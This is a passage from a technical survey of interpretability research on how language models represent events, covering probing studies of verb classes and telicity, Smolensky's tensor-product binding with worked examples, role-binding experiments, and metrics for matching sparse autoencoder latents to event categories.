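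*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes, but researchers can also design a control for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which states from a model's chain of reasoning will recover an answer when copied elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. An equivalent control for events would shuffle labels among sentences with the same verb. This requires verbs that can describe more than one type of event, such as "take" in "take the book" and "take an aspirin".

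### Verb classes and alternations

Much of the evidence about event types concerns alternations, which are pairs of sentence patterns that some verbs allow and others don't. For example, "break" allows both "Janet broke the cup" and "The cup broke", but "cut" allows "Margaret cut the bread" and not "The bread cut". In 1993, the linguist Beth Levin used alternations to sort English verbs into classes whose members often share some meaning.

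*Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (Yi, Bruno and colleagues, 2022) tested whether linear probes could predict which sentence patterns each of 516 verbs allows from the activations of BERT and three similar language models. Yi and colleagues trained the probes on three-quarters of the verbs and tested them on the rest. Only 74 of the verbs allow the double object, as in "gave Mary the book", so a probe that always answered no would be 86 per cent accurate on that pattern. The paper therefore also reported a correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 0 for a constant answer and 1 for a perfect one. For BERT it was 0.98 on the double object and 0.95 on the pattern in "The cup broke". Word vectors from an earlier study had scored 0.48 and 0.56.

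These results seem to hold for new verbs, but the verb vectors may have included information about the sentence patterns the probe was meant to predict. For every layer above the first, the researchers averaged a verb's activations over the grammatical sentences in their dataset. Only verbs that allow the double object could have double-object sentences in their average, so the probe may have detected traces of the sentence pattern instead of a property of the verb. Yi and colleagues found only modest improvements over the earlier vectors at the bottom layer, where they used no sentences. This is consistent with that problem, but also with the network computing verb classes in its later layers.

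The control task cannot settle the matter, because the probe was tested on new verbs and so could only perform at chance on their random labels. On a pattern that 29 per cent of the verbs allow, the probe was 98.5 per cent accurate and its selectivity was 42 points, so its accuracy on random labels was 56.5 per cent. Guessing yes 29 per cent of the time would give about 58 per cent.

*Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT* (2020) uses a stricter method. It replaces real verbs with an invented one, so BERT cannot rely on earlier exposure to the verb. After exposing BERT to the invented verb in one pattern of an alternation, the test compares the verb's probability in the other pattern with its average probability in unrelated patterns.

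Even a perfect probe for the double-object construction would not be a probe for ATRANS, the transfer of possession. "Tell" allows the construction ("told Mary the story") but is an MTRANS, a transfer of information. "Donate" is an ATRANS but doesn't normally allow the construction.

### Causatives and change of state

Probes can predict causation, which is closer to the meaning of an event. In *Implicit representations of event properties within contextual language models*, Seyffarth, Samih and colleagues (2021) searched for "causativity neurons" in models such as BERT. They report that about 10 per cent of the neuron activations were enough to predict causativity with fairly high accuracy. In a layer of 768 units, that would be about 77 units, far more than one per category. To know whether the selected units predict causativity better than others, one would also have to compare them with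 a random tenth of the units.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, probed two versions of Meta's Llama models on five-word sentences. An MLP predicted from the activation at the verb, with 100 per cent accuracy, whether the verb takes part in the alternation that "break" allows. Accuracy was still 100 per cent when the smaller model was given only the verb. The label is a fixed property of the verb, so a lookup table could match this accuracy.

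Feng and colleagues also used random labels and found accuracy close to chance, even on the word whose label the probe had to predict. This suggests that they drew a new label for each sentence instead of giving each word a fixed label. If so, the control could not reveal memorisation, because the words had no consistent labels to memorise.

Diagnostic puzzles make memorisation less useful. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a kind of visual intelligence test to language. A model receives a sequence of sentences that follow a hidden pattern and must choose the one that comes next. Each wrong answer breaks a particular rule, so the errors show which rule the model has missed.

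Some of the puzzles contrast verbs that change the state of something with verbs that can drop their object. "Mary broke the cup" and "Mary ate the soup" look alike, and both verbs can occur without an object. But in "The cup broke" the subject is the thing that changes, while in "Mary ate" it is still the eater. A model that tracks only the sentence pattern would confuse the two. Merlo and colleagues report that fairly simple systems built on language-model representations solve the puzzles well by detecting systematic patterns across sentences. This is better evidence of a general distinction than a score on familiar verbs, but the distinction concerns how verbs arrange their participants and doesn't separate possession from place.

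### Telicity

An event is telic if it has a built-in endpoint. Building a house is telic because it ends when the house is finished, but running is not. Events that share one of Schank's primitives can differ in whether they are telic. "Walk home" and "walk around" are both PTRANS, but only the first has an endpoint.

Telicity is useful for testing probes because it depends on the whole clause. "Ate an apple" is telic and "ate apples" is not, so the verb alone doesn't always give the answer. In practice, though, the verb is often a strong clue. *Aspectuality Across Genre* (2020) notes that English past tenses often go with completed events and present tenses with ongoing ones, so the form of the verb may be enough. The survey *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (2022) reports that BERT-style models do well on telicity datasets, but that it was unclear whether they capture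 the distinction. It reports no known probing studies at the time.

Feng and colleagues later trained an MLP to classify telicity from the activations of a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy was 82 per cent with the verb in its sentence and 75 per cent with the verb alone, compared with 51 per cent on random labels. A linear probe reached only 76 per cent with the sentence.

Objects such as "an apple" probably contributed little to the seven points that context added. An ordinary Llama model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "ate" can't depend on the words that follow. BERT, which processes text in both directions, scored almost the same (83 per cent). The probes seem to have relied mainly on the verb and the words before it.

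A classifier can score perfectly without using much information about events. Xia, Kordjamshidi and Ke (2026), in *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition*, trained one on twelve grammatical features of young children's speech. They derived the labels by comparing GPT-2's surprisal for each sentence with "in an hour" and with "for an hour". The classifier was 100 per cent accurate because it relied on a single clue, whether a word such as "a" or "the" followed the verb. On adults' speech to children, where that clue did not work, a similar classifier was 93 per cent accurate and relied more on the type of verb. Xia and colleagues did not probe activations, but a probe could use the same clue, since any language model has to distinguish "an apple" from "apples".

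### Whether models infer that an event was completed

Knowing that an event has an endpoint should affect what a model infers. If a boy was running, then he ran, but if a carpenter was building a gazebo, it doesn't follow that the carpenter built one. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) tests models on it with 400 items based on 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs. Each verb appears once with an interruption and once without. The model reads a sentence and must say whether a second sentence is true, false or unknown.

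Ma and Miyao tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. In the plain setting, they prompted the models to use strict logic and make no assumptions based on common sense.

| What the model reads | What it must judge | Correct answer | Accuracy of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | False | 3–47% |
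| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Unknown | 0–47% |
| The athletes were running, but it started to hail. | The athletes ran. | True | 85–98% |
| The athletes were running. | The athletes ran. | True | 97–100% |

In the ambiguous telic cases, where the text does not reveal whether the work was finished, the models wrongly inferred completion between 53 per cent (Qwen2.5) and 100 per cent of the time. Six of the seven did so in at least 94 per cent of cases. A model that always inferred "did" from "was doing" would also get near-perfect scores on running, so the models' scores there are no evidence that they understood the difference. Even when the text described an interruption, the models inferred completion in 46 to 75 per cent of the telic cases. Winograd used this kind of sentence to object to automatic inference, with an example in which someone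 mails a book but it never arrives.

Different prompts mostly moved the errors from one type of verb to the other. The results for Llama 3.1 show this most clearly.

| Prompt | Correct on "was building" | Correct on "was running" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 98% |
| Explains the linguistic rule | 36% | 99% |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 67% | 65% |
| Asks for three ways the event might fail | 97% | 0% |

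With the last prompt, the model stopped inferring that people who were building something had built it, but it also rejected the correct inference that people who were running had run. Stating the rule improved its answers without causing this error, but it still got most of the telic cases wrong.

The seven models date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Size made a large difference within the Qwen2.5 family. The error rate on ambiguous telic cases was 53 per cent at 7 billion parameters, 9 per cent at 32 billion and 16 per cent at 72 billion, while accuracy on running stayed above 90 per cent. The two larger models got only about half of the interrupted telic cases right. Ma and Miyao took their correct answers from semantic theory rather than from human responses, so some of the supposed errors may be inferences that ordinary readers would also make.

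Ma and Miyao also asked whether the models' errors come from their representations. They compared embeddings, vectors that represent a phrase's meaning, for pairs such as "was building" and "built". The two forms had a typical similarity of about 0.75 for verbs of creation and 0.78 for verbs of motion to a goal, such as "mail" and "deliver". The models made more errors on creation verbs, even though the embeddings separated process from result slightly better for those verbs. Ma and Miyao conclude that the embeddings encode the distinction, but that a strong expectation of success overrides it when the model answers.

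The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The embeddings came from BERT, not from any of the seven models that made the errors. The correlation between similarity and errors is strong (−0.93), but it is based on four groups of verbs and is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). "Was building" and "built" also contain different words, so almost any language model would give them different embeddings, even if it did not represent completion. A better test would probe one model's activations for completion and compare the results with that model's answers.

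### When probe scores don't predict behaviour

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a larger scale for syntax. They trained probes on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters to recover which words in a sentence depend on which others. They then tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. If decodable syntax drives this behaviour, models with better probe scores should do better on the pairs.

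They did not do noticeably better. One standard probe explained about 5 per cent of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant, and two other probes did no better. Agarwal and colleagues also examined 13 grammatical phenomena separately and found a significant relationship for only one, the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to. But a control probe trained on word meanings also predicted performance on a test of irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation like this may be a coincidence.

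They also compared the probe's results with the model's choices on individual sentences. To decide between "the keys are" and "the keys is", a model should need the link between subject and verb. On difficult cases of this kind, the probe's success in finding that link matched the model's success in choosing the right sentence only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. If the probe finds the link in half the sentences, one would expect a 50 per cent match even if the two were unrelated.

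Event information can also affect one kind of behaviour in a language model and not another. In "Sally frightened Mary because she...", readers tend to take "she" to be Sally, but if the verb is "feared" they tend to choose Mary, because the verb suggests who caused the event. Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, found that language models encoded this information and used it to interpret pronouns. The models did not use it to work out a sentence's grammatical structure, although people do.

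To find out whether a network uses ATRANS to work out who has the book, a researcher would have to intervene on the activations.

### Probing for Schank's primitives

None of these studies probed for Schank's primitives. The closest is *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?* (2022), which probes language models for categories from a hand-designed list of the most general kinds of thing. One experiment classifies words in context into six of these categories. The paper shows that researchers can test a symbolic inventory by probing, but its categories are not types of event like ATRANS and PTRANS.

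A probe for ATRANS would almost certainly score well on familiar verbs, since language models encode which verb they are reading. Sentences that use the same verb for different primitives would be more informative. "Give Mary the book" is an ATRANS and "give Mary the news" is an MTRANS, so the verb alone can't distinguish them. But the object alone could, because news is always information and a book is usually a thing. The researcher would therefore have to hold out objects as well as verbs, and include objects that fit both categories. For example, "give Mary the address" could mean telling her where someone lives or handing her the paper it is written on.

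## Representing who did what to whom

"John gave Mary the book" and "Mary gave John the book" describe the same type of event with the same words, so a network that recorded only the event type and the participants would represent them identically. A probe could identify every ATRANS correctly and still not show who ended up with the book. Schank's primitives distinguish the two sentences because they have slots for roles such as recipient. To infer from the first sentence that Mary now has the book, a network must link Mary to the role of recipient, which researchers call binding a filler to a role.

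### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks, then often called connectionist models, had no satisfactory way of representing who did what to whom. They started from the systematicity of thought, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbolic theory explains this easily, because the symbol "Mary" is literally a part of both thoughts and the same rule combines the symbols in either order.

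Some researchers had suggested that a network could represent the thought that John loves Mary as a set of active features: John-subject, loves and Mary-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that "Mary-object" and "Mary-subject" would be separate features, similar only in name. Nothing would then explain why a network that has one also has the other.

Feature sets also fail when a text describes two events. "John gave Mary the book and Tom gave Ann the coat" would activate John-giver, Mary-recipient, Tom-giver and Ann-recipient, along with features for the objects. The same features would be active if John had given the book to Ann and Tom had given the coat to Mary. More specific features, such as "giver of a book to Mary", would distinguish the two cases, but a network would need about as many of them as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has roughly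 as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds since the universe began.

They accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, but in that case the symbols would explain systematicity and the network would be only the hardware running them. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the debate, presents this as a dilemma. Either connectionism can't explain systematicity, or it does so by implementing a "language of thought" and therefore offers no alternative to one.

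### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, set out a method that began as a response to this attack. Every filler has a vector and so does every role. To bind them, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The result is their tensor product, written f ⊗ r, and a whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

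T = f<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub> + …

Suppose each vector has two numbers, with John = (2, 1), Mary = (1, 3), giver = (1, 1) and recipient = (1, −1). If we leave out the book for now, the sentence "John gave Mary the book" has two bindings, each with four products. In the table, "1st × 2nd" means the filler's first number times the role's second.

| | 1st × 1st | 1st × 2nd | 2nd × 1st | 2nd × 2nd |
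|---|---|---|---|---|
| John ⊗ giver | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary ⊗ recipient | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| **Sum: John gave Mary the book** | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Mary ⊗ giver | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| John ⊗ recipient | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| **Sum: Mary gave John the book** | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

The two sentences now have different codes. Simply adding the vectors for John and Mary would give (3, 4) for both.

Recovering a filler from the sum is called unbinding. It uses a second vector for each role, chosen so that multiplying it with its own role, number by number, and adding the results gives 1, while doing the same with any other role gives 0. For the giver, this vector is (½, ½). Applied to the code for "John gave Mary the book", it gives:

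(3 × ½ + 1 × ½, 4 × ½ − 2 × ½) = (2, 1) = John

The recipient's unbinding vector is (½, −½), and it gives:

(3 × ½ − 1 × ½, 4 × ½ + 2 × ½) = (1, 3) = Mary

Both answers are exact, although no single number in the code stands for John or for giving. Each of the four numbers depends on both people and both roles.

The book needs a third role, and keeping three roles separate requires vectors of at least three numbers. If the object's role were a two-number vector such as (1, 0), which lies halfway between giver and recipient, unbinding the giver would return John plus half the book. Smolensky shows that unbinding is exact while a structure stays within the network's capacity and degrades gradually beyond it.

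Two gifts in one story cause a similar problem, because unbinding the giver would return John plus Tom. Smolensky's method can handle this by binding each gift to a further role, such as "first event", so that John's part in it is John ⊗ giver ⊗ first event. Each further binding makes the representation larger. If each vector has 100 numbers, a triple product has a million.

Tensor products account for systematicity in the sense that any filler can combine with any role. It is less clear whether they are more than an implementation of symbols. Smolensky thinks they are, because the network would process these codes by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel, not by applying symbolic rules one after another. But Fodor and Pylyshyn required a representation to literally contain its parts, as a sentence contains the word "Mary", and the sum does not contain "Mary" in that way. According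 to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was still generally unclear whether Smolensky's model and its competitors had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Tensor products are useful for studying event primitives mainly because they give a testable prediction. If a network uses them, John as giver and John as recipient should share a filler vector, and all givers should share a role vector. If the network instead has a separate feature for every combination of filler and role, there would be no such shared vectors.

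### Fitting tensor products to language models

Smolensky showed that a network could use such a code. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, examined how well it describes the activations of six trained models. They used a single template, as in "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, which makes 29,645 sentences. They analysed each sentence into three pairs: (actor, subject), (see, verb) and (chef, object). Then they trained vectors for the fillers and roles, together with a matrix W and a constant vector b, to approximate the model's activation h:

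h ≈ W(f<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub> ⊗ r<sub>3</sub>) + b

Three of the models were embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. The others were language models, for which h was the last layer's activation at the full stop. R² is the share of the variation between sentences that the formula explains, measured on sentences not used to fit it.

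| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse for language models because training doesn't optimise the activation at the full stop to summarise the sentence.

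They then built standard interpretability tools directly from the fitted vectors. A linear probe for the subject, for example, amounts to undoing W, unbinding the subject role and finding the closest filler. On Qwen3-8B, this probe identified the subject in 99.7 per cent of sentences, compared with 99.9 per cent for an ordinary trained probe. On ModernBERT the difference was larger (89.6 against 99.3 per cent). They also built sparse autoencoders with one latent for each word in each role, such as "actor as subject", and these explained 92 to 99 per cent of the variance.

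Zhang and McCoy tested the effect on behaviour with prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should end in "linguist". In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run, here on a prompt with a different subject, and checks whether the answer changes. Instead of running the model on the second prompt, Zhang and McCoy calculated the difference between the two subjects from their fitted vectors. This had almost the same effects at each layer and word as ordinary patching, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models.

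The fit itself is little evidence of whether "actor" is the same filler in both roles. The filler vectors had 128 or 256 numbers, but the sentences used only 82 nouns and verbs. Because each vector has more numbers than there are words, W can map "actor as subject" and "actor as object" to any two vectors, related or not. The formula would therefore fit just as well if the network had 159 unrelated features, one for each word in each role. These are the features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. The probes, latents and patches all come from the same fit, so they have the same limitation.

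A further experiment provides better evidence for shared fillers. Zhang and McCoy removed seven nouns from subject position and seven others from object position, fitted the formula to the remaining sentences, and tested it on sentences with the missing combinations. For the three embedding models, the average R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. If a noun's features as a subject and as an object were unrelated, there would be no basis for predicting what "professor" contributes as a subject from what it contributes as an object. However, R² covers the whole sentence, most of which was familiar, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment on the language models.

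### Subject, agent or giver

Zhang and McCoy supplied the roles themselves, and they used only one template, so "subject" could mean several things. The subject is always both the first noun and the one who sees, helps or teaches. The patching prompts don't distinguish these possibilities either, because "linguist" is the only person the second sentence hasn't mentioned yet.

For an ATRANS, the differences matter. In all four sentences below, the book passes from John to Mary.

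| Sentence | Grammatical subject | Agent | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John gave Mary the book. | John | John | John | Mary |
| Mary was given the book by John. | Mary | John | John | Mary |
| Mary received the book from John. | Mary | unclear | John | Mary |
| Mary stole the book from John. | Mary | Mary | John | Mary |

A network that has ATRANS should treat John as the source of the book in every case. A code for grammatical subjects would group the last three sentences, and a code for agents would group the first two.

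Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, varied sentence structure to separate grammatical subjects from agents. Their first experiment compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive sentence that keeps the roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active one that reverses them ("The author saved the lawyer"). If roles dominate the representation, the passive sentence should be more similar to the original than the reversed one is.

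In all four models tested (BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B), the original sentence was more similar to the reversed sentence than to the passive. People rated the passive as more similar. The models' results may be partly due to shared words, since the reversed sentence has exactly the same words as the original, whereas the passive adds "was" and "by".

The second experiment used sentences about giving in twelve structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each sentence also had a version with the man and woman swapped. Denning and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict, from the difference between two sentences' activations, whether the roles were the same or reversed. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, so it couldn't rely on features specific to particular structures.

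Accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent, where chance is 50. A middle layer of GPT-2 did best, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on which structures the researchers held out. For comparison, about 70 per cent of human participants rated sentences with the same roles as more similar than sentences with reversed roles.

Attention heads, which determine how much each word's activation draws on the activations of other words, gave much better results. Denning and colleagues could test only BERT's heads this way, because in the other models a word can't draw on later words. A classifier using the weights in BERT's best head distinguished same from reversed roles with 79 per cent accuracy, and did almost equally well however much the structures differed. In most structures, the verb and the direct object in this head both drew more on the giver than on the recipient, whether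 the subject was the giver or the recipient.

### Role information before and after fine-tuning

Denning and colleagues mainly tested whether a single vector summarises the roles in a sentence. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) instead tested whether a network's activations help answer questions about roles. A typical question about the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park" is "Who took a walk?", and the answer is "the dog".

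The researchers trained four small language models on Wikipedia text and compared three conditions. In the first, the network's layers kept their random starting values. In the second, the layers came from the language model and stayed frozen. In both, the researchers trained a linear readout to mark the start and end of the answer. In the third, called fine-tuning, they trained the whole network on the questions. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers from 0 to 100.

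| Parameters in the layers | Untrained | Language model, frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Language modelling therefore provides useful information about roles, but fine-tuning adds a great deal, especially in the larger networks. The untrained networks are a control, like the random labels used with probes. Their scores measure how well the task can be done from the question and the words of the sentence, without any learned layers.

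The table probably overstates how much role information the frozen layers contain. In the first two conditions, the researchers also trained the word vectors fed into the first layer, because the input includes a marker between question and sentence that the language model had not been trained on in that position. When they froze every word vector except the marker's, the largest network scored 31.6, against 28.0 for its untrained counterpart. The second largest beat its untrained counterpart by 2.7 points, and the two smallest did not significantly beat theirs. Most of the gain in the table therefore depended on letting the word vectors adapt to the task.

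Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for individual neurons that respond to particular roles. They chose up to 20 neurons per layer whose activity distinguished one role from the others, set them to zero, and measured the change in F1 on questions about that role. In their own networks, removing the agent neurons lowered the score for agents by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. They interpret the increase to mean that these neurons interfere with the role in larger networks.

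These figures are hard to interpret because each comes from a single run, and the networks scored only 2 to 8 points overall on this test's questions even before the researchers removed any neurons. Removing location neurons had no effect in the two smallest networks, but their location score was already zero and could not fall.

The replications on existing language models are more reliable because each had five runs and used randomly chosen neurons as a control. In these runs, the researchers did not retrain the network after removing the neurons.

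| Model | Parameters | Agent neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 | +0.1 |

A small set of neurons matters for agents in the smallest models but hardly at all in the larger ones, which supports a shift towards a more distributed code. The replications do not support the interference that Griffiths and Musolesi report in their own networks, because the increase of 0.5 points is well within the variation between runs.

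### Why the findings are compatible

Zhang and McCoy could read out the subject almost perfectly, while Denning and colleagues' classifiers could barely distinguish "the man gave" from "the woman gave". Both results are possible if a model's activations record the grammatical subject and object and whether the sentence is active or passive, which together determine who the giver is. A linear classifier can only add these facts up as separate pieces of evidence, but whether the subject is the giver depends on whether the sentence is active or passive. The man is the giver in "The man gave the woman the milk" and the recipient in "The man was given the milk by the woman". This problem doesn't arise with a single active template, because the subject is always the giver.

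The similarity results don't rule out event roles either. Even the exact tensor-product code for John and Mary would produce them if the activation also contained a large enough signal for sentence structure. Suppose a fifth number is 3 for active sentences and −3 for passive ones:

| Compared with "John gave Mary the book" | Code | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | (3, 1, 4, −2, 3) | 1.00 |
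| Mary was given the book by John (same roles) | (3, 1, 4, −2, −3) | 0.54 |
| Mary gave John the book (reversed roles) | (3, −1, 4, 2, 3) | 0.74 |

The reversed sentence is more similar, as in Denning and colleagues' first experiment, but unbinding still identifies the giver exactly in all three cases. Overall similarity reflects the largest differences between activations, which may not be the ones a model needs to answer a question.

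It also matters where and when researchers read a model's activations. Denning and colleagues mostly examined one vector at the end of the sentence, whereas Griffiths and Musolesi put the question first and read the activation at every word. A model may use an attention head to work out who gave what without storing the result in a summary of the sentence. Tang and colleagues studied stories about boxes and likewise found that models collected the relevant facts only once the question was clear. Fine-tuning could therefore improve scores by teaching a network to combine information it already had, though Griffiths and Musolesi's results do not show whether this happens.

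### Proto-roles

All these studies treat a role as a category that a participant either fills or doesn't. If roles are graded, as Dowty argued, a network might instead represent properties such as acting on purpose and have no separate code for "agent".

Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025), in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, tested whether a language model's judgements about such properties match its role labels. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to label participants with PropBank's numbered roles and, in the same response, to say which properties each participant had. For "give", ARG0 is the giver, ARG1 the thing given and ARG2 the recipient.

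The answers were largely consistent with Dowty's theory. The model labelled 90.5 per cent of the participants it classified as instigating the event as ARG0, and 79.2 per cent of those it classified as changing possession as ARG1. The exception was movement, which Dowty lists among the properties of agents. Only 29.6 per cent of the participants that changed location were ARG0, while 53.2 per cent were ARG1.

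This doesn't show that the model works out roles from properties. If it did, one might expect role errors to come with property errors, but in a sample of 100 role errors, only 56 came with an error about any of the sixteen properties. Asking for the properties also lowered accuracy on roles in the main test, from 93.6 per cent to between 89.0 and 91.5 per cent, though it helped in some cases. For example, in a sentence about wineskins that begins "They would break", GPT-4o recognised that "they" undergo the breaking only when it also had to consider properties.

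Spaulding and colleagues conclude that language models encode something like a hierarchy of event roles. But their evidence is the models' answers to prompts, not activations, and a model trained on text about semantic roles could give consistent answers regardless of how it represents events internally.

Graded roles could still be compatible with tensor products, because a role vector can be a sum of property vectors. The vector for a giver might combine "instigates the event" with "loses the object", and the vector for a thief might combine "instigates the event" with "gains the object". The thief's vector would then resemble the giver's because both instigate the event, and the recipient's because both gain the object. To represent ATRANS, a network must encode who loses and who gains the object as well as who acts. The sentences about giving can't show whether a model does this, because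 the person who acts in them always loses the object. Adding sentences with "steal" or "take" would separate acting from losing the object.

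## Matching learned units to an inventory

The latents of a sparse autoencoder have no names. If we call one ATRANS, we claim that the sentences that activate it are largely those a person would label as transfers of possession. Several measures quantify this agreement, and each can hide some kind of error.

### Scoring one latent

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences, of which 100 describe an ATRANS. One latent is active on 60 sentences, and 48 of those are ATRANS. Precision is the share of the latent's sentences that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's sentences on which the latent is active. F1 is their harmonic mean:

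precision = 48 / 60 = 0.80

recall = 48 / 100 = 0.48

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.48 / (0.80 + 0.48) = 0.60

A latent that was active on only ten sentences, all about bequeathing, would have perfect precision because precision doesn't count misses. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a latent that was active on every sentence would have perfect recall. F1 penalises both errors but doesn't show which one occurred. A latent that was active on 167 sentences, 80 of them ATRANS, would also have an F1 of 0.60. It might represent something broader than transfer, such as dealings between two people, whereas the original latent might represent something narrower, such as trade.

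F1 also depends on how common the category is. A latent that is active on every sentence scores 0.18 here, but it would score 0.67 if half the sentences were ATRANS. Some studies instead report the AUC, the probability that a latent is more active on a random example of the category than on a random example of anything else, with ties counting as half. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the category is, so it can be high despite many false alarms when the category is rare. The latent with a precision of 0.80 has an AUC of 0.73 if it is treated as either on or off. If only 1 per cent of sentences were ATRANS and its hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its AUC would still be 0.73, but its precision would fall to 0.27.

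### Scoring a group of latents

One category may correspond to several latents because of feature splitting. Suppose the researcher adds three more latents and counts a sentence as ATRANS if any of the four is active.

| | Active sentences | ATRANS among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Four latents | 135 | 95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

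A group's recall is often called its coverage. Coverage does not count the 40 false alarms, and adding latents to the group can never lower it. A group of 59 unrelated latents, each active on a random 5 per cent of sentences, would cover 95 per cent of the ATRANS sentences and 95 per cent of all the others.

The choice of group also matters, because the four latents with the best individual scores may all be active on much the same sentences. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overlap by building the group one latent at a time. The algorithm picks the latent that best matches the category, sets aside the examples it covers, and picks the next latent to match what is left. It stops when F1 no longer improves. On image models, the resulting groups consistently matched human labels better than single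 latents did.

Part of that advantage comes from having more combinations to try. A dictionary of 131,072 latents contains about 10<sup>19</sup> possible groups of four, so an F1 of 0.81 for the best group is not directly comparable with 0.60 for the best single latent. The score also does not show what the group consists of. Four latents, one each for "give", "sell", "lend" and "steal", could reach 0.81 even if the network represents nothing that the four verbs have in common.

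### Scoring a whole inventory

To test all of Schank's primitives at once, a researcher can require a one-to-one assignment, matching each primitive to a different latent, and choose the assignment with the highest total F1. This prevents a "mail" latent from counting as both ATRANS and PTRANS. However, it hides cases where a primitive is split across several latents, because ATRANS would get the score of a single latent even if three others covered most of the remaining ATRANS sentences.

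One-to-one assignment can also fail when a network represents a category by the absence of a feature. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that latents for plural nouns influenced the verb more than latents for singular nouns did in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They suggest that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of that mark. A search for a "singular" latent could then fail even though the model distinguishes singular from plural.

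Clustering measures ignore the names of the units. The researcher puts each sentence in a cluster with the others that share its most active latent, and then compares the clusters with the categories. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of sentences that are together in both groupings and corrects for chance:

ARI = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (average of the two groupings' totals − number expected by chance)

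The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity, which is highest when each cluster contains only one category, and completeness, which is highest when each category falls into only one cluster. In terms of entropy H:

homogeneity = 1 − H(category | cluster) / H(category)

completeness = 1 − H(cluster | category) / H(cluster)

Suppose the 1,000 sentences fall into ten categories of 100, and the latents split every category into two clusters of 50. Then 49,500 pairs of sentences share a category and 24,500 share a cluster, and every pair that shares a cluster also shares a category. By chance, about 2,428 pairs would share both, so the ARI is 0.64. Homogeneity is 1 and completeness is 0.77, so the V-measure is 0.87. The V-measure isn't corrected for chance, so it would still be 0.50 if every sentence had its own cluster, while the ARI would be 0. Both measures average over the inventory,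 which can hide a complete failure on one category, and neither allows "mail" to belong to two clusters.

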